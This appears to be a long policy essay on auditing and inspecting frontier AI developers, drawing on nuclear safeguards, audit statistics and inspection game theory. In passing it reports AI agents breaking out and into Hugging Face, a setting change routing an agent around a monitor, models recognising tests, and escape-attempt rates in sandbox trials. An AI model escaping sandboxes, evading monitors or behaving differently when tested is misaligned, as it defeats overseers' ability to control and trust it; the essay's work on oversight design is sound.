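Inspectors could recover more fully from one of the two losses in Iran than from the other. If they got back in and found all 440.9 kilograms of the most enriched uranium, they could be fairly confident that none of it had gone into a bomb. They have no starting count for centrifuges, because they have not had access to the workshops since February 2021. If they found 5,000 machines in a warehouse, they still wouldn't know whether Iran had made 5,000 or 6,000.

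Compute is more like the centrifuge workshops than like uranium, which inspectors can still weigh after a year without monitoring. An inspector who returns after a year and finds all 10,000 of a developer's chips in their racks knows that nobody took them away. But without a protected log, there may be no evidence left of what the chips computed in the meantime.

Iran has allowed some visits to the nuclear power station at Bushehr, including in June and September 2026. On September 9, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran replied that safe access to the bombed sites was materially impossible, and that it would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported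 that on November 18 Grossi was still asking for gradual, technical steps that would let inspectors return.

### Chips, weights and uranium

People who design verification for AI often start from the nuclear example, with good reason. Advanced AI chips are scarce, expensive and countable, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Harack and colleagues argue that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is a physical asset. Chips, like uranium, have a supply chain, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

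The division between correctness and completeness applies almost unchanged to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking declared uses of compute from ruling out undeclared ones. It splits the second task into accounting for the use of known data centres and checking that there are no hidden ones. Iraq had failed on both of these last counts, doing secret work inside an inspected research centre and at other sites.

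Many of the tools of arms control also carry over to AI. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods, including satellite images, customs records, whistleblowers and visits to chip factories, and find precedents for several of them in nuclear and other fields. They also note that a state could evade these methods by putting a data centre underground, building it inside a power station to disguise its electricity use, or relying on older chips. They hope that the strengths of some methods will cover the weaknesses of others. The IAEA has also combined methods in this way since Iraq.

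The analogy with nuclear inspection is weakest for model weights, which are what the chips produce. Nuclear inspectors rely on the fact that uranium doesn't multiply. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520 at the end, and the inspectors investigate if it has 510. But an engineer can copy a checkpoint and leave the original unchanged, so a seal on one copy gives no assurance about any other. The new copy might be the starting point for another reinforcement-learning run that costs a small fraction of what the first model cost to train.

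Inspectors can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample at any time, but a chip that has just finished a prohibited training run is identical to one that has been used for weather forecasting. Wasil and colleagues therefore think that inspecting data centres would probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept logs of their activity. A developer might also evade inspection by spreading a run across many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that such distributed training will become practical with little loss of efficiency, though they assume this to test their proposals, not as a forecast.

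They are still hopeful. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about computation in data centres, but could within about five years if they made a serious effort. They point out that modern cryptography already lets strangers across the world check one another's digital claims. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that digital things are impossible to verify, but the internet's security systems mostly authenticate messages that someone chose to send, and a hidden training run sends no message.

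The nuclear precedent is most useful for the limit claim and the completeness claim, which depend on counting chips and accounting for how their time is used. It is much less useful for the procedure claim. A kilogram of plutonium is dangerous whether or not its owners followed procedure, so the IAEA has had little reason to develop ways of checking whether a team reviewed its work properly before starting.

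### Companies as the inspected party

An AI inspector will often deal with a company, while the parties to arms treaties are states. This difference matters less than it might seem, because many of the chemical plants that the OPCW visits belong to private companies with trade secrets to protect. Their governments have signed the convention and are responsible for getting the inspectors in. A company legally required to admit inspectors can't suspend its participation the way Russia did.

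The developers' commitments of 2026 are voluntary, though, and a developer can withdraw from one more easily than a state can leave a treaty. The commitments also lack the reciprocity of arms treaties between rivals. American inspectors were stationed at the gate in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors at the gate in Magna, and each government knew that if it expelled the other's inspectors, its own would be expelled too. Rival AI companies are unlikely to let each other's engineers read their training code, so they have to use an independent inspector, and a developer that expelled one would not lose any inspection access of its own.

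Inspected parties also have reasons to refuse. Iran has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Whether or not the accusation is true, a state that fears attack has reason to keep the exact location of its uranium secret. An AI developer has a similar but less serious worry, because an inspector who can read its weights and training methods could leak them or have them stolen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore favors techniques that let inspectors check a claim without seeing the secrets behind it.

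If a developer refuses access, inspectors can treat the refusal as evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement could define failure to cooperate as a violation or, as nuclear inspectors do, presume that it indicates one. The September vote on Iran followed this logic. It has not brought the inspectors back, but it left no doubt among those involved that the figure of 440.9 kilograms describes June 2025. After a one-time inspection of an AI developer, nobody has a continuing right of access that the company could visibly refuse, so people may keep citing the finding long after the facts have changed.

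## Whether an audit can be repeated with comparable results

A second audit can update an out-of-date finding about an AI developer, but its results may differ from the first even if nothing at the company has changed. Auditors choose the tests, the tools and how hard to try, and they may choose differently the second time. They have no equivalent of the scales an IAEA inspector uses to weigh a container of plutonium. If those scales are accurate, the inspector can attribute any difference between the container's weight in March and September to the plutonium.

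Three properties determine what a second audit can show:

- **Repeatability:** the same auditor applies the same method to the same system again and gets about the same result.
- **Reproducibility:** a different auditor applies the method to that system and gets about the same result.
- **Comparability over time:** auditors apply the same method to a system that has changed, and the difference in results reflects the change.

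Outsiders who care about later training runs want audit results they can compare over time. This requires the audit to be repeatable, and also reproducible if the auditors change between visits.

Auditors can answer some questions more consistently than others. Two auditors counting how many of twenty training runs have sign-offs dated before the run began should get the same number, but they may well disagree about whether a company has a good safety culture. Model evaluations are somewhere in between, and most published measurements of repeatability are about them.

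### When the method could explain the difference

Suppose auditors plant ten faulty environments in the hypothetical developer's queue in March, and the developer's reviewers catch nine. In September, auditors plant another ten, and the reviewers catch seven. The reviewers may have become careless, or the September auditors may have hidden the faults better.

In a hypothetical case, an outsider thinks it 20% likely that the reviews have got worse since March. If they have, auditors will report a marked decline 60% of the time, whether they reuse the March method or devise their own test. At a company where nothing had changed, auditors who reuse the March method would report such a decline only 5% of the time, so their report raises the outsider's belief to 75%. Auditors who devise their own test might report a decline half the time at an unchanged company, so their report raises the outsider's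 belief only to 23%.

New methods are still good for finding what the previous auditors missed. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists two uses of outside assessors: confirming a developer's safety claims and adding independent methods. An auditor who adds independent methods can't easily confirm the developer's claims at the same time.

### What to hold fixed

Each row of this table gives an invented way in which the September audit could differ for the wrong reason.

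| What to fix | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Claim tested | March auditors check that environments have no route to the internet, and September auditors check only that no agent used one |
| Criteria | A sign-off by someone on the same team counts as a pass in March and a failure in September |
| Access | Auditors read raw logs in March and staff summaries in September |
| Sampling | Auditors draw runs at random in March and accept the developer's suggestions in September |
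| Tools | A new grading model marks the same answers more harshly |
| Elicitation effort | Evaluators spend two weeks improving their prompts in March and an afternoon in September |
| Thresholds | Auditors move the failure rate that counts as alarming after they see the results |
| Record-keeping | March auditors keep only their totals, so nobody can check how they counted |

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model to show what it can do, and it is the hardest item to keep constant. A prompt that works well on the March model may work badly on the September one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, therefore recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators always grade in the same way, but allows them to adapt the prompts when they want to know the most a model can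 do. In that case, it seems sensible to keep the effort constant, such as the number of staff and days.

If evaluators adapt a test by trying fifty prompts and reporting the best score, some of that score is luck. To limit this, the network suggests tuning prompts on 70–80% of the test items, as a starting point, and saving the rest, unseen, for the final result.

Developers don't currently give evaluators a consistent amount of time. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If SecureBio had 20 days with the next model, it would probably find more, even if the two models were equally capable.

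### How many trials it takes

Even if auditors fix everything in the table, chance will produce some differences. Suppose they put a checkpoint through 300 independent trials and it never tries to leave its sandbox. If its true rate of trying is p, the probability of seeing no attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The auditors set this to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a model makes no escape attempts in 300 trials, auditors can say with 95% confidence that it tries to escape in less than about 1% of episodes. In general, no failures in n trials gives an upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A rate below 1% may still be too high. A model that tries to escape in 0.5% of episodes has a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials, and would make about 500 escape attempts in a training run of 100,000 episodes.

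The limit applies only to that checkpoint and to tasks like the ones in the test, and it assumes the trials are independent. If the auditors ran 30 tasks ten times each, and the model behaves the same way on every run of a task, they effectively have 30 trials and a limit of nearly 10%.

Comparing two audits takes more trials than people tend to expect. Suppose a model fails four of 200 trials in March and its successor fails eight of 200 in September. The observed failure rate has doubled, but if the underlying rate had stayed the same, the twelve failures would split at least this unevenly about 38% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 1.3 percentage points better to 5.3 points worse.

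These results don't show whether the system got worse or stayed the same. For an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 4%, the auditors would need about 1,140 trials in each audit. Running that many is easy if each trial is a short question, but not if an agent works for six hours on each one. The fall from nine catches in ten to seven in ten is even weaker evidence of a change.

### How well AI evaluations repeat

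*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured repeatability by running coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which agents fix faults in real software. Across twelve combinations of model, settings and supporting software, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. With typical variation between runs, evaluators would need about nine runs of each agent to detect a real improvement of two points, and 36 to detect an improvement of one point.

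Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next token, did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. It then diverged, with a plan to "search for" a piece of code in the first run and to "check" the source code in the second. The first run produced a broken patch and the second a working one. Tiny differences in how chips round numbers can start such a divergence.

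Scores can vary much more when a language model does the grading. *LiveMCPBench* tests how well agents use software tools, and its grader writes new marking criteria each time. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one configuration, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Two single runs would therefore have to differ by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure settings also shift coding scores by several percentage points.

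*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compares three nearly identical reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same small checkpoint. The resulting models scored within 1.5 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, and most of the variation across the tests came from noise in the testing. A developer that repeats a training recipe almost exactly may therefore get a model of about the same ability. However, the tests did not measure conduct, and developers usually start a new run because they want a different model.

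### What happens when someone else runs the test

There is less evidence on reproducibility, because outsiders seldom repeat one another's tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. In 96.5% of cases, the published report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

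Developers also compare their models with scores they didn't measure. According to *The novelty exposed* (2026), developers reran the competing models under one set-up for only eight of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, and copied some or all of the scores from elsewhere for 22. Scores reported for the same test can also cover different sets of problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble.

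*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how British, European Union and Australian government bodies jointly tested two open models, E and F, on cybersecurity tasks, with agreed settings and ten attempts at each task. Model F's results were inconsistent on 57% of the 79 tasks in one set, where it solved each task on some attempts and failed it on others. Faults in the test machines, such as missing files, appeared in 13% of model E's failed attempts and 40% of model F's. The agents could have worked around these faults, but an auditor using machines without them might have recorded higher scores for both models, and model F's score might have risen more.

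In a separate part of the exercise, reviewers of the French-language tests found that two grading models disagreed with human judges in 10% and 14% of the fraud cases, and in 20% and 34% of the cases about leaking sensitive information. The written record is also inconsistent about which model was sensitive to temperature. The detailed results show that model E got worse at higher temperatures while model F was largely unaffected, but the closing recommendations reverse the two. Someone who relied on the recommendations to repeat the test would therefore tune the wrong model.

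Evaluators acknowledge these problems. Anka Reuel told NPR that moving from testing a model to testing a whole system, or several agents together, adds more sources of variation, and she called the result "a mess". Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests of scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. The researchers also said that some studies were well designed. They praised the controls in a study by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who objected to people grouping it with the others. Anecdotes are especially hard to compare over time because nobody knows how many attempts it took to produce them.

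### What has to vary

A repeatable result can still be wrong, because a broken task can give the same misleading answer each time an auditor runs it. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, are broken.

A repeatable test can give the wrong answer, as it did with Volkswagen's diesel cars. Regulators measured exhaust fumes in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. Other laboratories could have reproduced the official results, but on ordinary roads the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and the company admitted the deception in 2015.

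A developer that knows the questions can prepare for an audit with much less effort, sometimes without meaning to cheat. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) give the example of FrontierMath, a mathematics test. OpenAI had undisclosed access to it, including many of the answers. They point out that using test scores to choose between versions of a model can spoil a test in a similar way to training on it.

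Models may also recognise tests without being programmed to, which can make a better score hard to interpret, as with OpenAI's o3. The network warns that a model may notice it is being tested without ever mentioning it.

Auditors should therefore keep the same rule for choosing tests but change the tests themselves. They could draw new tasks each time from a large secret pool, plant different faults, and come on days the developer can't predict. However, new tests add noise to the results. When researchers reworded multiple-choice questions five ways without changing the meaning, models gave at least two different answers in 15–30% of cases, according to *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025).

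Auditors can reduce this problem for models by using an old checkpoint as a fixed reference. Suppose the March checkpoint scored 60 in March. In September, the auditors run the new test on both that checkpoint, which scores 66, and the new model, which scores 76. The March checkpoint hasn't changed, so its six-point rise comes from the test or from chance, and only the remaining ten points are evidence about the new model. Saved answers help when the grader changes. *CARE-MH* (2026) describes replacing old grading models with newer ones on a mental-health test, which shifted the scores substantially although the answers were identical. Auditors who kept the March answers could regrade them to measure such a shift and correct for it.

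The correction assumes that a change in the test affects both models equally, which isn't always true. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and promotes its own benchmark, reran a coding test after blocking ways for models to find existing solutions. The score of one Claude model, Opus 4.6, changed by less than a point, while that of the later Opus 4.8 changed by 9.1 points. Some of the newer model's apparent progress on the original test may have come from being better at finding those solutions. Audits of staff and procedures have no fixed reference for such a correction, because nobody can preserve the reviewers as they were in March and test them again in September.

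### Standards boards and checklists

Someone has to decide what stays fixed, guard the secret tasks and notice when a test has stopped working. Manheim and colleagues want an independent audit standards board to do this, and point to similar bodies in accounting, aviation and nuclear power. They think industry-led standards lack credibility, and warn that inconsistent national rules for medicines have led to duplicated work and harm to consumers. They also want the board to examine the development process. For instance, before training a model, developers could record what they expect it to be able to do, so that auditors can check the prediction afterwards.

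Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accounting firms auditing public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and common terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. An accreditor could also measure reproducibility directly by giving several audit firms the same checkpoint and logs and publishing how far their conclusions differed. Bodies that accredit laboratories do something similar when they send many laboratories the same sample and compare the results.

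The main worry about standards is that they turn into checklists. Manheim and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through several underlying models and gained image input and image generation in less than a year, so a standard written for the first version would have missed much of what mattered by the end. Brundage and colleagues share the worry and want auditors to be free to choose specific methods and follow up on what they find. METR found that changing one setting could route an agent around Anthropic's monitor, which is a good argument for that freedom, since a checklist can't include a flaw its writers haven't thought of. But each choice left to auditors could also explain why two audits reached different results.

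Auditors could get most of the benefits of both fixed and open-ended testing by splitting each audit into two parts. They would repeat a fixed core of tests at every visit, use only those results for comparisons, and spend the remaining time investigating whatever they chose. When the board revised the core, auditors would run the old and new versions side by side once so that earlier and later results could still be compared. The open-ended part would uncover problems that the developer could fix, and the board could add the best tests from that part to the next core.

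The network's official 2026 guidance covers automated tests of what models can do, but does not yet cover tests of agents, safeguards or how models tend to behave. An auditor who wants to know whether September's agents are more likely than March's to break out of their sandbox will find advice on keeping logs and counting trials, but will have to write most of the test procedure from scratch.

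## How often to inspect, and how many runs

Auditors who can repeat their measurements still have to choose when to return and which training runs to examine. A developer starts runs all year, so some will begin and end between visits.

### Four ways to set the date

Charnock and colleagues compare four ways of timing reviews when evaluators can't stay at a developer permanently. The easiest to arrange is a review at the developer's discretion, with no promise of another. METR's pilot at Anthropic was of this kind, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. Because nothing limits the time before the next review, a developer with something to hide can keep delaying it.

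Reviews could instead follow a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Nobody has to decide whether another review is due, and auditors can check whether the developer has fixed the faults they found last time. But a problem that arises a week after one review may go unnoticed until the next, and a developer that wants to hide something can plan around the dates.

If defined events trigger reviews, inspectors come when the risk has changed, for instance when a developer gives its AI agents new tools. They miss slow changes that never trigger a review and events that the developer doesn't notice or report. If the event is an incident, the inspectors arrive after the harm has occurred.

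Inspectors of food and drug factories make unannounced visits because these give them the best chance of seeing an ordinary day. Such visits are awkward for an AI developer, which may need time to vet the inspectors, prepare laptops for them and arrange supervision, and may even have to pause a large training run. A few unannounced visits a year will also miss many runs.

Charnock and colleagues suggest combining periodic reviews with follow-ups after major events, as a stopgap until evaluators can be present continuously.

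### Catching a run in progress

Suppose an invented developer carries out a 60-day run that breaks a rule, and any inspector on site during those 60 days would notice. If the developer starts the run without thinking about inspectors, a single annual inspection day falls within it with a probability of 60/365, or about 16%. Four evenly spaced days raise this to 66%. Four days chosen independently at random give

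1 − (1 − 60/365)⁴ ≈ 51%

Inspecting on random days works less well here than inspecting at even intervals, because two visits sometimes fall in one run and none in the next.

If the developer knows the dates, the chance drops to zero for both the annual and the quarterly visits, because a 60-day run fits into a 91-day gap. A longer run wouldn't help the inspectors much, because the developer could save a checkpoint the day before they arrive, run something innocent during the visit, and resume afterwards.

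Random dates also have a weakness. If the developer knows that there will be four visits a year, it can wait for the fourth, which in about 49% of years leaves at least 60 days before New Year. Drawing one random day in each quarter catches 61% of runs that the developer starts without thinking about inspectors, but it does badly against a developer that waits for a visit before starting. In about 81% of years, at least one of the four visits comes early enough to leave 60 days without a visit in the same quarter.

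The solution is a schedule in which past visits give no information about future ones. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) calls such a plan "memoryless". Inspectors could draw lots every morning, with a 4-in-365 chance of a visit that day. A 60-day run would then face a 48% chance of at least one visit, regardless of its start date. The drawback is an unpredictable workload, since the inspectors would make more than four visits in about 37% of years and none in about 2%.

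The table shows how these chances depend on the length of the run, for a developer that ignores the inspectors when it picks a starting date.

| Length of run | One day a year | Four evenly spaced days | Four independent random days | 4-in-365 chance every day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 days | 3% | 11% | 11% | 10% |
| 30 days | 8% | 33% | 29% | 28% |
| 60 days | 16% | 66% | 51% | 48% |
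| 120 days | 33% | 100% | 80% | 73% |

If the developer knows the dates and is willing to pause its runs, every figure in the two columns for scheduled days falls to zero, while the last column stays the same.

Inspections also have to be frequent enough to catch violations in time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) analyses inspections with a "critical time" within which inspectors must detect a violation. The IAEA's detection goals for nuclear material rest on a similar idea. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents started breaking into Hugging Face three days after they got through the rebuilt package server. To be sure of arriving within three days of such a breach, inspectors would have to visit about 120 times a year. Automatic monitoring therefore has to detect dangers that develop this fast, while inspectors check the monitoring systems.

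### Why the best schedule is random

In game theory, an inspection game is a contest between someone enforcing a rule and someone tempted to break it. The study of these games grew out of arms control in the 1960s. In an early work, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector with a fixed number of checks should spread them over a series of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

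Checking bus tickets is a simpler case, which Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works through. If inspectors check everyone, every passenger buys a ticket, and the company is paying inspectors to find nothing. If it therefore stops checking, passengers stop paying, and it has to start again. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so the solution is for the company to check at random, just often enough that dodging the fare costs as much on average as paying it:

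chance of a check = fare / fine

If the fare were €3 and the fine €60, the company should check 5% of trips. At 3%, dodging would cost €1.80 on average, so every calculating passenger would dodge.

Avenhaus notes that the actual figures in Munich roughly fitted this formula, but the inspectors still brought in only about half of what they cost, partly because regular fare-dodgers recognised them before they could check anyone. An AI inspector who had to wait two days for a visitor's pass would have the same problem, because the developer would know about the visit in advance.

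Unlike a passenger on a single trip, a developer can wait to see whether the inspector has visited before deciding to cheat. Von Stengel's model, used earlier to show how little one visit in twelve months deters, accounts for this. If the penalty equals the gain from cheating, the inspector's best plan is to visit with a 1-in-13 chance in each of the first eleven months and a 2-in-13 chance in December. December's chance is higher because a developer that reaches it without a visit knows one is coming and doesn't cheat. A December visit therefore only prevents cheating, while an earlier one might catch the developer cheating and lead to the penalty as well.

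With one visit, the developer can expect about 85% of what it would gain from a violation if there were no inspector. By von Stengel's formula, four visits reduce this to 42%, or to 33% if the developer can't tell when an inspection has happened. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives remote surveillance as an example of inspections that the other side may be unable to observe. An inspector who copies a scheduler's logs from outside, on days the developer doesn't know about, would have the same advantage.

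Ball and Knoepfle (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, study an employer who checks whether a worker on a long project is making an effort. They find that periodic inspections are best if effort mainly brings breakthroughs sooner, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns. Effort spent on safety rules mostly delays breakdowns, so their result supports random inspections here, to the extent that a model of an employee applies to a company.

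Avenhaus and Krieger also distinguish inspection games from quality control, where faults are accidents and nobody is trying to hide them. The invented developer Orrin, which is honest but keeps reorganising, needs something like quality control, and a regular schedule suits it well. Pell, which complies only while someone is watching, is playing an inspection game. Outsiders who don't know which kind of developer they have should make at least some visits random.

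### Heavier penalties or more visits

A larger fine lets the bus company employ fewer inspectors. Avenhaus derives the same trade-off for arms control. If inspectors never raise false alarms, the inspected party does best to comply when

chance of detection > gain / (gain + penalty)

Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by skipping a safety check in a 60-day run. With a 16% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed about $254 million to deter the developer. With a 51% chance, $48 million would be enough. In von Stengel's model, one visit a year with a penalty about 14.5 times the gain deters as much as four visits a year with a penalty equal to the gain.

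Penalties can only partly replace visits. A huge fine does nothing to prevent unintended violations, and an honest developer may refuse to join a voluntary scheme if one false alarm could ruin the company.

False alarms also affect incentives. If everyone always complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, and the inspector would have good reason to stop. The inspected party would then have good reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can avoid this problem by announcing its inspection plan in advance, provided the inspected party believes it will follow the plan. A law requiring audits is one way to make the announcement believable, because auditors can't drop the audits after a few years without finding violations.

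### How many runs to examine

Inspectors who missed a run while it was in progress can still read its records, as long as the developer kept them. They then have to decide how many runs to examine. Suppose an invented developer carried out 40 runs last year, two of which broke a rule, and auditors examine eight at random. One of the bad runs escapes the sample with probability 32/40, and if it does, the other escapes with probability 31/39. The chance that the auditors find at least one is

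1 − (32 × 31) / (40 × 39) ≈ 36%

To have a 90% chance of finding at least one violation, inspectors would have to examine 27 of the 40 runs. That number depends heavily on how many violations there are.

| Runs that broke the rule, out of 40 | Chance that a sample of 8 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 36 |
| 2 | 36% | 27 |
| 4 | 61% | 17 |
| 10 | 92% | 8 |

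A small sample of runs can reveal frequent lapses but will often miss rare ones. If inspectors find no skipped checks in a sample of eight, that is fair evidence that the developer doesn't skip its checks a quarter of the time. It is poor evidence that the developer never skipped one, and Pell might skip only the check that mattered most.

These figures also assume that auditors recognise every violation they look at. If they recognise 70%, the chance of finding at least one of the two bad runs in a sample of eight falls from 36% to 26%.

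Checking a developer with more runs for habitual rule-breaking takes relatively little extra work. If 20 of 400 runs broke the rule, the same 5% as before, auditors would need to examine about 43 for a 90% chance of finding one, 16 more than at the smaller developer. But if only one of the 400 runs broke the rule, they would need to examine 360 for the same chance.

Auditors can improve on a simple random sample by inspecting most heavily where a developer would gain most from cheating. Avenhaus reports this as a result from arms control and adds that violations will be concentrated in the same places. Suppose four of the 40 runs are very large. The auditors could examine all four and a random four of the other 36, so they would be certain to look at any large run that broke the rule. Their chance of finding at least one of two violations among the small runs would be 21%, compared with 36%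 for a simple random sample of eight from all 40, but this is usually a worthwhile trade.

Whatever method auditors use, they can sample only from the runs on the list. Dresher warned in a 1962 summary that the inspected party may tamper with the whole collection from which the inspector samples. An AI developer could leave a run off the list, or record a large run as five small ones to keep it out of the group that auditors always examine. The list itself therefore needs to be checked against the chips and the hours they ran.

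### Events that should bring inspectors back

Some changes justify a new inspection whatever the calendar says. A reasonable list of triggers for the invented developer might be:

- a new run above an agreed size
- a large delivery of chips
- a change to a monitor or to what AI agents have permission to do
- a serious incident, or evidence that a safeguard has failed

Charnock and colleagues would also call for a review after large increases in what a model can do, or when models are given more computing power while they work on tasks. They note that the review can be limited to what changed. If a developer replaces one monitor, inspectors might plant some faults and see how many the new monitor catches, without repeating the rest of the inspection.

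The triggers for a new inspection need exact wording, which developers can try to evade. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer can stop a run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ and start another from its last checkpoint, so the rule should add up the compute from all the runs that contribute to one model. If the limit is much lower, a developer that starts a dozen reinforcement-learning runs from one checkpoint may set off a dozen reviews, and inspectors will soon start skimming them.

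The more serious weakness is that outsiders usually depend on the developer to report the event, and Pell won't. Even an honest developer can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face break-in ended to work out that the agents were its own. By then, the hole in the original package server, which should have brought inspectors in, was almost two months old. Some staff had noticed the hole early on, so a strict duty to report failed safeguards might have helped.

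Inspectors can test whether a developer is reporting properly. Suppose the developer made ten changes in a year that should have triggered reports and left three unreported. An inspector who picks four of the ten at random from the developer's own engineering records and looks for the matching reports has an 83% chance of finding at least one missing. A missing report is also easier to prove than most violations, because nobody has to judge whether the change was dangerous. Some triggers also leave evidence with outsiders, such as a supplier that knows how many chips it delivered or the victim of a break-in.

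### What law and policy require

Illinois has gone furthest towards regular audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must hire an independent third party for an annual audit, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. A developer is large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor examines whether the developer complies with the act and assesses its internal controls for ensuring compliance.

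A developer could complete six consecutive 60-day training runs between two annual audits, and seven between October 2026 and the start of the audit duty. The gap between audits matters less if the auditors read records from the whole year. In another of Avenhaus's models, a thorough inspection at the end of each year detects any violation with certainty. If the penalty is larger than the gain from a full year of undetected cheating, the inspected party complies even with no visits in between.

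Illinois is unlikely to meet either condition. Auditors who sample will miss some violations, and the fines, which Latham & Watkins put at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would deter a violation worth $50 million, as in the earlier example, only if the chance of detection were above 98%. With a 16% chance of detection, the same fine would deter only violations worth less than about $200,000. But the act also requires publication of audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so a developer that fails an audit could lose customers as well as pay a fine.

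The act also has its own event triggers, which require developers to report but not to admit an inspector. A developer that makes a material change to its published safety framework must publish the change, with reasons, within 30 days, so outsiders might not learn of a new rule until a 60-day run under it is half finished. It must also publish a report on its assessment of catastrophic risks before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Developers must report critical safety incidents too, according to LegiScan.

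The Illinois act drew partly on California's SB 53, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Charnock and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified outside evaluators test their models. That requirement doesn't by itself provide for outside inspection of the training infrastructure.

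Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that, under the White House accord of September 2026, companies are expected to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment, and to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls work. But the accord is not legally enforceable and sets no single testing method, and its terms as listed in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* include no interval between audits. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could use those meetings to set an interval and let the auditor choose some of the dates.

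According to Newsday (2026), an earlier executive order lets the federal government vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before public release, if the developer agrees. Like the Illinois reports on new models, this check applies only to models the developer plans to release to users. OpenAI had no plan to release the research models it was training in May and June 2026, so neither rule would have called for a review before their agents reached Hugging Face.

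## Accounting for computing power

A large training run that a developer leaves off its list still uses chips, electricity and weeks of time, so inspectors can look for it by checking how those resources were used.

Chips are the usual starting point because inspectors can count them and few companies supply them. One company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Developers also need a growing number of them, since the compute used to train frontier models roughly doubled every six months over the decade before the board wrote. Inspectors could try to account for electricity instead, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that electricity has so many other uses that they would have to look into far more than AI.

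The accounting itself is simple arithmetic. A developer with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If its declared runs, customer use and idle time account for 7.1 million of them, at most 100,000 are left, so a secret run of a million chip-hours can't have happened on those chips.

### From counting chips to explaining their hours

Inspectors begin by counting and identifying the chips. Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors at a data centre compare each chip's unique identifier with the declared inventory, confirm that only approved models are in use, and add up the site's computing power to see whether it exceeds any agreed limit. They would also look for tampering, check security, and examine records of large training runs. If the chips keep activity logs, inspectors could use them to check that only licensed code ran.

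Inspectors can check an inventory of 100,000 chips without reading every serial number. If 5% of the declared chips were missing, a random sample of 59 entries would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This method detects only missing chips. To find undeclared chips, inspectors have to search the building.

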